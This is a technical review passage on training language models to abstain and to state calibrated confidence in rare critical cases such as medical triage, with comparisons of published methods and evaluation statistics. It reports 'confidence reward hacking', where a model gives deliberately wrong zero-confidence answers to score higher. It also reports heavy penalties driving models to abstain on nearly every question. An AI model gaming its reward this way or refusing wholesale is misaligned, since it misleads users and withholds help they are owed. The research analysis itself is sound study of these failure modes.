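$$\tilde g = A\,\Delta\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|\Delta\|^2}{2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ points in the same direction as $a$ but is shorter by $\rho = \sqrt{2\delta}$ if the advantage is negative, and longer by $\rho$ if it is positive. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the SHAPO gradient compares with the ordinary one as follows.

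| Distance of the action from the usual one | Bad action | Good action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.99 times | 0.99 times |
| 2 | 1.15 times | 0.86 times |
| 3 | 1.30 times | 0.76 times |
| 4 | 1.45 times | 0.68 times |

The method can also be seen as pessimism about the policy's own parameters. Mani and colleagues show that, under a simple model of uncertainty, the worse policy is the most likely one whose performance falls in the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of possibilities. If $\delta$ is fixed, $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate. With $\delta$ at 0.005, $\alpha$ is about 16% after 100 independent samples and 0.08% after 1,000. Mani and colleagues also tried keeping $\alpha$ constant, and both versions beat the ordinary algorithm.

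SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both when added to four existing algorithms, with five training runs each. The tests used simulated control tasks such as walking without falling and reaching a goal without entering hazards. SHAPO also led to fewer episodes with extreme levels of safety violation. Perturbing only the network that predicts future reward didn't make exploration safer, so the benefit depends on perturbing the policy itself.

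Mani and colleagues did not test SHAPO on language models. It could slow learning on critical cases where the right answer is rare. For example, SHAPO would weaken the update towards a rare emergency referral, whereas inverse-frequency weighting would strengthen it. Like RePULSe, SHAPO suits a model that is usually right and occasionally dangerous, but only RePULSe searches for the dangerous actions.

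### Guarantees that limit gains as well as losses

Gupta applies limited change to search rankings. A system learns from clicks, but people click on items near the top partly because of their position. Correcting for this produces noisy estimates when data are scarce, so a newly trained ranking can be worse than the one in use. Gupta calls a new policy safe if it does at least as well as the current one.

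One of his methods maximises a lower confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how useful a ranking is. Its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on a model of how people click. Another, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), is designed to provide a guarantee that holds even when users behave in unexpected ways.

Such a guarantee also limits how much a new ranking can improve on the current one. If nothing is assumed about how users behave, only an unchanged ranking is certain to do no worse, so a method that changes the ranking can at most limit the loss, for example by clipping. Suppose a ranking's value is the sum of attention times relevance, and clipping keeps the attention each item receives within 20% of its current level. The new ranking's value would then be between 80% and 120% of the current one's, whichever items are relevant.

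Requiring a new model to perform no worse than the current one is sensible for a search engine that works reasonably well, but not for a triage model that misses most emergencies.

### Pessimistic reward estimates

A designer can also apply pessimism to the reward, which avoids restricting every change to the model. The designer trains several reward models and uses the lowest score, or the average score minus a multiple of the models' disagreement. Mani and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning work mostly handled uncertainty similarly, using groups of networks that predict future reward.

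In an invented case based on the 5% example, three reward models each give the safe answer a score of 2. Two give the dangerous answer 0, but the third is flawed and gives it 9. The dangerous answer's average score is 3, so training on the average at $\beta = 1$ raises its probability from 5% to 12%. Its lowest score is 0, so training on the minimum instead lowers that probability to 0.7%. One accurate reward model is enough to prevent the mistake, and the policy can still learn from the correct signal.

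Training on the minimum score can also make a good answer less likely. Suppose that, in an unusual emergency, two models score the safe answer at 3 and the third, which was not trained on anything similar, scores it at −1. All three score the familiar but dangerous advice at 0. The average favours the safe answer by 1.67 and reduces dangerous answers to 1%. The minimum favours the dangerous answer by 1 and raises dangerous answers to 12%. This kind of pessimism penalises unfamiliar answers, and the right response to a rare emergency may be unfamiliar.

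A designer could instead raise $\beta(x)$, the strength of the KL penalty, where the reward models disagree and lower it where they agree. This would tie the limit to the chance of a wrong reward more directly than a severity score does. But if all three models were trained on the same labels, and those labels contained no emergencies, the models could agree on a wrong reward in an emergency. The minimum of their rewards would then be wrong too, and the low disagreement would loosen the limit where it is most needed.

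## Why are trained models confidently wrong, and what corrects it?

Trained models are often confidently wrong because the usual reward gives credit for right answers but does not penalise wrong ones. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and high confidence carries no penalty. Penalising errors, or scoring the model's stated confidence, corrects much of this in small and mid-sized models on mathematics and question answering. The correction is weakest where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which may well include rare critical cases.

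### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an answer with a chance $q$ of being right earns $q$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore does better than abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) credits Kalai and colleagues with the argument that common training objectives favour guessing for this reason.

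When a reward scores abstentions the same as wrong answers, GRPO pushes the model away from abstaining. If two of eight outputs are right, five are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as each wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward with only two levels quickly drove abstention to almost zero.

Confidence also tends to end up near certainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME24, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but overconfidence still rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only the ranges where confidence is higher.

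Ma and colleagues slightly overstate their theoretical explanation. They claim that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single right output. But a policy that splits its probability between two right outputs earns the same reward, so an optimal policy can be extremely certain but doesn't have to be.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final decision. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task, covering common-sense questions and content moderation. Each cell below shows accuracy, then expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

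| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5% / 29.9 | 68.6% / 7.4 | 73.7% / 24.4 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 78.8% / 19.0 | 79.2% / 4.6 | 86.2% / 11.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2% / 16.2 | 83.7% / 3.5 | 87.8% / 12.2 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 74.9% / 23.0 | 76.0% / 11.9 | 79.8% / 20.2 |

GRPO lowered the calibration error here only because the model made fewer mistakes. On the two moderation sets, the GRPO model's calibration error equals its error rate, as it would if the model were always certain. A hospital couldn't use that confidence to decide which cases a clinician should check.

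The two studies are compatible because Ma and colleagues started with a model that had room to become more certain, while Yaldiz and colleagues started with models that were already close to certain.

Yaldiz and colleagues trace this overconfidence to the reasoning that comes before the decision. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the untrained models and found that between 94.6% and 99.9% gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. If a triage model has already written that the pain is probably muscular, it will write "home" with near certainty, because that answer follows from the reasoning. Any doubt is in the reasoning, and the final token's probability doesn't reflect it. Reinforcement learning then has almost no outputs with lower certainty to reinforce.

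Their remedy adjusts the probability of the decision token directly during reinforcement learning. It kept accuracy about the same as ordinary GRPO and cut calibration error by up to nine points. However, even a nine-point cut from 24.4 would leave the CommonsenseQA model much worse calibrated than the supervised one.

### When does abstaining pay?

A designer can make abstention worthwhile by charging for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Answering then earns

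$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The rule also works backwards. A designer who wants answers only above a confidence of $p$ sets $\lambda = p/(1-p)$.

GRPO can apply this rule without a separate estimate of $q$, because the other outputs in the group provide one. Suppose five outputs are right, one abstains and two are wrong.

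| Penalty $\lambda$ | Right | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0 | −1.69 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | −1.72 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the group's average reward is 0.375, so abstaining does worse than average and training discourages it. At $\lambda = 5$ the average is −0.625, so training encourages it. The average changes sign at $\lambda = 2.5$, where the threshold is 71%, the same as the accuracy of the group's answers (five right out of seven). Training makes abstention more likely whenever that accuracy is below the threshold.

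The size of the penalty matters only if a group contains all three outcomes, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it when the group has just two reward levels.

### Telling a model about the penalty isn't enough

The simplest approach is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 leading models of the time, using school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models were allowed to abstain and were told that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were still wrong more than 10% of the time. Newer models may respond better, but a small model that the researchers trained themselves had the same problem. Raising its stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered its abstention rate on medical questions from 6.6% to 5.9%, when the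 rate should have risen.

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the reward and trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. For logic puzzles and medical questions, they used Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of the penalty.

The puzzles ask which of five to seven people always tell the truth and which always lie. Without a penalty, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell to a few per cent, and the models abstained on far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training, but this later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. That state is hard to escape because eight abstentions all receive a reward of 0, which gives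 GRPO no signal.

A four-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics shows how the cost of caution rises.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The first step removes about five points of errors and loses less than one point of right answers. Raising the error penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 points of errors but loses nearly 25 points of right answers, or about seven for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

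The medical results are less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25,600 short multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA and also tested it on the longer clinical cases in MedQA.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | MedMCQA: answered / right when answering | MedQA: answered / right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% / 50.1% | 100% / 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% / 59.3% | 75.6% / 56.6% |
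| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% / 75.5% | 26.0% / 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% / 87.0% | 5.6% / 85.7% |

Accuracy on the questions answered is above the threshold in every row, and the pattern also holds for the unfamiliar question format. But the model has to decline 93% of the questions to reach 87% accuracy on the rest. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 99%. Training a model to abstain can't supply missing medical knowledge, so a weak model becomes safer mainly by answering fewer questions.

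The model also had trouble telling which medical questions it would get wrong. With a penalty of 1, it mostly abstained on 2,020 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The model trained without a penalty got 37.6% of those right, not far below its overall 50.1%. On competition mathematics, the corresponding figures were 33.6% and 88.5%, so the model was much better there at abstaining on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

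#### Asking again after an abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues also use abstentions to decide when to ask another model. Their cascade starts with the most cautious mathematics model and moves to a less cautious one each time the answer is "I don't know". It gets 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, close to the 91.1% that the unpenalised model reaches by majority vote over 16 samples.

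For critical cases, this can undo the benefit of the training. The full cascade is wrong 10.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the cautious model alone. In the logic puzzles, repeatedly asking the same model until it answered raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also its wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. Handing the abstentions to a clinician instead would keep the error rate low.

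#### What a moderate penalty achieves

Wei and colleagues used ordinary GRPO and the same three-level reward, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. They tested two models on four sets of factual questions, with and without access to retrieved documents. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
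| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 38% |
| No documents, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37% |
| No documents, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 41% |
| With documents, two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 52% |
| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 70% |

When the model had no documents, ordinary reinforcement learning increased both its right and wrong answers, because the model guessed where it had previously abstained. Adding a third reward level cut errors by about two-thirds compared with the two-level reward, but also lowered the share of right answers by six to eight percentage points.

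At $\lambda = 1$ the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. On average it does, but the average again hides overconfidence on the cases it handles worst. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, the model without documents was right 8.2% of the time and wrong 16.0% of the time, so only about a third of its answers were right.

### One model for every threshold

Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty. A hospital would rather have one model and require 99% confidence for answers about chest pain and 70% for answers about a cold.

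Early attempts to train a model to adjust its answers to a stated penalty had little success. Wu and colleagues sampled a confidence target $p$ for each training prompt, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to $p/(1-p)$, but the model's error rate barely changed with the target. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried something similar on mathematics, changing the stated penalty moved the abstention rate by only eight points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

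He and colleagues blame GRPO for the failure of Wu and colleagues' method. They found that most groups during training contained only one or two reward levels, so changing the target left the advantages unchanged. This may not explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues saw if they used Dr. GRPO there, as they did for their puzzles. They suspect that the model learned to act on the average penalty.

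The method that He and colleagues propose, RLEC, drops the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. This creates a new problem, since a target of 0.99 implies a penalty of 99 and a few such prompts can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward for a prompt by $(1-p)^b$:

$$\text{right: } (1-p)^b \qquad \text{abstain: } 0 \qquad \text{wrong: } -p\,(1-p)^{b-1}$$

At a target of 0.9 and $b = 0$, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9. At $b = 1$, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio is still nine to one, so the threshold stays the same, but the prompt has a tenth of the influence. Training raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and more stable updates later.

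He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight test sets. Its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Restoring the normalisation made the abstention curves for different targets nearly coincide, which supports the diagnosis.

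For the larger model, the average shortfall below the target was 0.001 when the researchers pooled all questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it was 0.368, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training. A model would have a shortfall of 0.368 if about 9% of its answers were right, whatever the target. RLEC abstained more often on this set, which reduced the damage from wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable, and it would have scored better by never answering.

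### Scoring the confidence that a model states

A model can also report its confidence and leave the decision to someone else. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced, asks for an answer and a confidence $c$. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the reward as

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score.

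| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A confident error now costs more than three times as much as a hesitant one. Honesty is also the best policy. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

which is highest at $c = q$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model says 60%, and 0.24 if it says 95%. The best possible reward, $q^2$, also grows with $q$, so the model gains by finding a better answer.

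This reward is closely related to the abstention rule, because stating a confidence of 70% amounts to answering whenever the threshold is below 70% and abstaining whenever it is higher. He et al. prove that the RLCR reward equals twice RLEC's final reward, with $b = 1$, summed over all possible targets, so RLCR covers every threshold rather than the single one used in RLEC.

Evidence on which works better is mixed. Across He and colleagues' pooled test sets, RLEC met its targets more closely than RLCR at both model sizes. However, RLCR had the better overall score at 4 billion parameters, and RLEC had the better one at 30 billion. RLCR's confidence values also came only in steps of 0.1, too coarse to distinguish 95% from 99%. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, a model trained in the style of RLCR matched Reinforced Hesitation when errors were not penalised and did worse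 when they were.

#### A heavier penalty can reward wrong answers

A designer worried about confident errors might double the squared-error term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show why this is dangerous. With a weight of $k$ on that term, an honest answer earns on average

$$q - k\,q(1-q)$$

At $k = 2$, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model does better with the wrong answer. This happens whenever $q$ is below $(k-1)/k$, so at $k = 5$ it affects every case on which the model is less than 80% sure. Critical cases that the model finds difficult would be among the first affected.

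Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can arise on practical data sets. Their main theorem says exactly when a reward avoids it. Let a right answer earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$. Honesty and effort are both optimal, at least in the weak sense that nothing else earns more, if and only if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

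Under the first condition, the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. Under the second, a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one at the lowest confidence. The squared-error reward meets the first condition for any positive weight $k$, but the second only if $k \le 1$.

Designers can still penalise near-certain errors more heavily by choosing a different reward curve. Tan and colleagues list one that gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer then receives −2.05 at 95% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. If a model reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, the exaggeration lowers its average reward by only 0.008 under RLCR, but by 0.14 under this alternative. The difference matters in critical cases, where a 10% risk and a 1% risk can call for different decisions.

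### Punishing errors that training has made likelier

Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE) changes the size of GRPO's penalty for a wrong output and doesn't ask the model for its confidence. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, compare the probability of each wrong output under the current policy with its probability under the reference:

$$s_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

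They then multiply its negative advantage by

$$1 + \alpha \log\big(1 + e^{s_i}\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an error whose probability has grown about sevenfold ($s_i = 2$) gets 3.13 times the usual penalty. The multiplier is 1.69 for an error whose probability hasn't changed and 1.05 for one that has become twenty times less likely. Correct outputs keep their usual advantages.

The paper's theorem relates the extra penalty to a regulariser that sums, over all wrong outputs, each one's probability times $\log(1+e^{s})$. Lowering this regulariser would discourage errors that have become more likely since training began. In the limit of infinitely many samples from the current policy, ACE follows the gradient that lowers the regulariser, plus a leftover term that weakens the correction. The leftover term appears because ACE treats $s_i$ as a constant when it computes the update. The theorem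 characterises the direction of the change but doesn't show that confidence ends up matching accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested ACE on mathematics with three models of seven or eight billion parameters each. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems that the models solved in at least one of several attempts.

| Model | One attempt, GRPO / ACE | 32 attempts, before training | 32 attempts, GRPO / ACE |
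|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4% / 74.2% | 93.5% | 91.3% / 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4% / 70.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% / 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9% / 54.1% | 84.8% | 79.3% / 81.5% |

Ordinary GRPO made the models worse at finding a solution in 32 attempts. ACE recovered that loss for the two Qwen models and part of it for Llama. The single-attempt gains are within the reported uncertainty. ACE also reduced the share of errors that became more likely than under the reference model, which are the errors it directly penalises.

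It isn't clear how selective the penalty is in practice. Xu and colleagues divide $s_i$ by the number of tokens, a step the theorem doesn't include. If a 500-token error has become 22,000 times more likely, $s_i$ is 10 but the divided value is only 0.02. Its penalty is then 1.70 times the usual one, compared with 1.69 times for an error whose likelihood hasn't changed. Some of the benefit could therefore come from penalising all errors more strongly. A comparison with a uniform 70% increase in the penalty would show whether it does.

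ACE also measures how much a model's confidence has grown, rather than how high it is. If a model has always sent patients with a certain kind of heart attack home 95% of the time, that error gets no special correction because its probability hasn't changed from the reference model. An error that has risen from 1% to 7% gets nearly double the penalty. ACE is therefore better suited to problems that reinforcement learning introduces than to those a model already has.

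### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident, and its right outputs tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones, the update that raises accuracy works against the update that improves calibration. The accuracy update makes right outputs more common, which also raises average confidence, while the calibration update pushes average confidence down. This would explain why adding calibration to the reward can reduce accuracy.

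The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration update, and its conclusion depends heavily on this. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 92% confidence on right outputs and 88% on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, so it is overconfident by 40 points. If training raises accuracy to 51% by moving probability from wrong outputs to right ones, average confidence rises to 90.04% and the gap shrinks to 39.04 points. More generally, such a shift cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. So when the target changes with accuracy, improving accuracy narrows the gap. The conflict is real for a confidence update that takes the current accuracy as given, but calling it "fundamental" overstates it.

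Tan and colleagues prove that a single reward can have its optimum at a policy that is both as accurate as possible and calibrated. Their theorem does not cover how easily training reaches that policy. Updates can interfere with each other during training even when the two goals share an optimum, so neither proof refutes the other.

The experiments also leave open whether RLCR reduces accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found RLCR 4.3 points less accurate than their own method, which matched ordinary GRPO. In He and colleagues' tests, RLCR was 0.8 points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning at 4 billion parameters and 0.3 points more accurate at 30 billion. The loss seems to depend on the model, the data and the details of training.

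Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the rewards for accuracy and calibration from interfering by applying the first to the reasoning tokens and the second to the tokens that state the model's confidence. The target confidence combines the output's own correctness, scored 0 or 1, with the fraction of outputs in its group that are correct. If two of eight are correct, that fraction is 25%, which is a less noisy signal than the score of a single output. On Qwen3-8B, DCPO reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128, while average accuracy rose by 11.8 points.

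Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward doesn't always make honesty optimal, because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. The flaw is most serious when errors are rare. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on some type of emergency. In a group of eight outputs, all eight are right 66% of the time, so the target is usually 100%. An absolute difference favours the median target, which is also 100%, so it trains the model to state full confidence even though it is wrong one time in twenty. A squared difference would favour the mean, 95%.

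### Confidence in critical cases

None of these methods sets the penalty by the severity of the individual case. Mohamadi and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a penalty for a whole domain, suggesting 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. Wei and colleagues fix it at 1. In RLEC the target can differ between prompts, so an operator could require more confidence for a question about chest pain than for one about a cold, but He and colleagues drew their training targets at random and did not test this use.

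A model can be well calibrated on average and still be severely overconfident on critical cases. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and is right on 91% of 980 ordinary cases but 41% of 20 critical ones. Overall it is right exactly 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. Under RLCR, learning to report 41% on the critical cases would improve the average reward by only about 0.005, which is a weak training signal. Severity weights could strengthen that signal if they multiplied the whole reward for a critical case. Multiplying only the squared-error term would encourage deliberately wrong answers.

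The abstention rule also assumes that passing a case on costs nothing. If abstaining costs $a$, answering pays when

$$q > \frac{\lambda - a}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 9, the threshold falls from 90% to 70% if the delay carries a penalty of 2. A patient with a suspected heart attack may lose more from waiting for a second opinion than from an unnecessary immediate referral, though unnecessary referrals also have drawbacks.

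A single penalty for every wrong answer is too crude for triage. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient's chest pain has an 85% chance of being muscular and a 15% chance of being a heart attack. With $\lambda = 5$, the threshold for answering is 83%, so the model answers "muscular" and the patient goes home. If a missed heart attack has a loss of 50 and a needless emergency visit has a loss of 1, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 0.85 for the emergency department. Sending the patient home is better only if the chance of a heart attack is below about 2%. The model's confidence in the most likely diagnosis can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still lead to the wrong decision.

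The decision requires a reliable probability for the dangerous alternative. Puri and colleagues extend RLCR in this direction by training an eight-billion-parameter model to list several answers with a confidence for each. They asked it for three diagnoses per patient on DDXPlus, a data set of patient descriptions that each have several plausible diagnoses. The model scored 0.77 for covering the plausible diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary RLCR model sampled three times, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%. The reward still weights every diagnosis equally, so a list of three leaves out a heart attack if it is only the fourth most likely explanation.

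## How can safety on rare cases be measured?

Measuring safety on rare cases requires hundreds of critical cases and a score that keeps severe errors separate from minor ones. Even then, the result depends on who decides which errors are severe. In one medical study, two AI judges scored the same responses, and the improvement was almost twice as large under one judge's scores as under the other's.

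### How many critical cases does a test need?

A model can pass every critical case in a small test and still be dangerous. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, it passes $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Critical cases, none failed | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
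|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, or about 470 if the model fails one of them. Murphy and Saenz had two cases in diagnostics, so even a perfect result on both would be almost no evidence of safety. If 2% of patients are critical, a random sample would need 15,000 patients to include 300 critical ones, so evaluators usually have to collect critical cases deliberately.

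Comparing two models takes more cases. Suppose training halves the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.025 \times 0.975\,\big]}{(0.05-0.025)^2} \approx 900$$

critical cases. With only 200 each, the expected result is 10 failures against 5, and two equally safe models would differ by that much about one time in five. Testing both models on the same cases can help. If the better model fails only on cases that the other model also fails, about 310 cases are enough. If their failures are unrelated, there is no saving.

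A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. Three failures in 60 cases is a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 14%.

A clean result for critical cases as a group can also hide a problem with one kind of emergency. If the 300 clean cases cover ten kinds equally, each kind has 30 cases and an upper bound of 9.5%. Checking many subgroups raises the risk of false alarms. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one. Evaluators can reduce that risk by naming the important subgroups in advance or correcting for the number of comparisons.

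Adding test cases doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed train on different sampled outputs and can end up with different failure rates. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, however large the test. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 1.9 points. Sampling the same patient twelve times measures the model's behaviour on that patient more precisely, but adds no patients or training runs.

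### RadSaFE-200 and dangerous overconfidence

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, introduce RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before they ran any model, a radiologist labelled the risk of each of the 865 possible answers. The labels support three measures of harm:

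- A **high-risk error** is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on it.
- An **unsafe answer** is a wrong answer that directly supports an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation, which is a stricter standard.
- **Dangerous overconfidence** is a wrong answer with a high-risk or unsafe label and a confidence of at least 0.80.

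Confidence here means consistency. Most models answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln(m+1)}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers and $m$ is the number of options, with one added for invalid responses. On a question with four options, a model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 scores 0.88. If it gives that answer 18 times and the same alternative twice, it scores 0.798, just below the threshold. Dangerous overconfidence on these questions therefore requires the same harmful answer at least 19 times out of 20.

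The threshold is a choice, so Wind and colleagues also ran sensitivity analyses with other values. The score can take only certain values, so some changes to the threshold don't affect which cases are selected. For a four-option question with 20 answers, any threshold from 0.80 to 0.87 selects the same cases, while 0.79 would also select some of the 18-out-of-20 cases.

The study tested 34 openly available models in six conditions that differed in what text the model received before answering. It trained none of them, so it provides no evidence about training methods, but training researchers could use its measure. The table shows averages over the models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong answers that were high-risk.

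| What the model could read | Accuracy | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
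| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

The clean evidence was a short explanation written by the radiologist, who knew the right answer. Wind and colleagues rightly treat the results obtained with it as an upper limit, since no hospital could supply such an explanation for a question it hadn't already answered.

#### Do accuracy and safety really part?

Accuracy and safety diverge less than the study's title suggests. Clean evidence reduced high-risk errors and other errors by almost the same proportion, so the high-risk share of wrong answers barely changed. The distracting sentence increased wrong answers overall by 27%, which is not far from the 35% rise in high-risk errors. The gap looks larger in Wind and colleagues' comparison because they set the percentage rise in high-risk errors against a drop of only 1.6 points in accuracy.

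The retrieval systems give better evidence that accuracy can improve while safety gets worse. Both drew on Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Standard retrieval supplied passages from a single search, while agentic retrieval broke the question into parts, searched for evidence on each option and wrote a report. The agentic system was 2.1 points more accurate than standard retrieval, but its rate of dangerous overconfidence was also 2.3 points higher. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would therefore favour the system that made more errors that were both consistent and harmful.

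The 2.3-point difference in this comparison is fewer than five questions per model, and the study reports it as descriptive, without a significance test. All 34 models read the same agentic report for each question, so a few misleading reports could account for much of the increase. Compared with no retrieval, dangerous overconfidence under agentic retrieval fell for 14 models and rose for 18.

#### The same questions defeat many models

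High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. When the models saw only the question, 15 of the 200 questions each produced high-risk errors in more than half of the models, and those 15 accounted for about 46% of all such errors. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 made a high-risk error. The study therefore contains far less information than 40,800 independent evaluations would, because testing another model on the same 200 questions adds little evidence about other questions.

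Agreement between models is weak evidence of safety. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and found that all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. If each model independently got a fifth of questions wrong, all three would be wrong together on less than 1% of them. Consistency within a model doesn't help much either. When models were given only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

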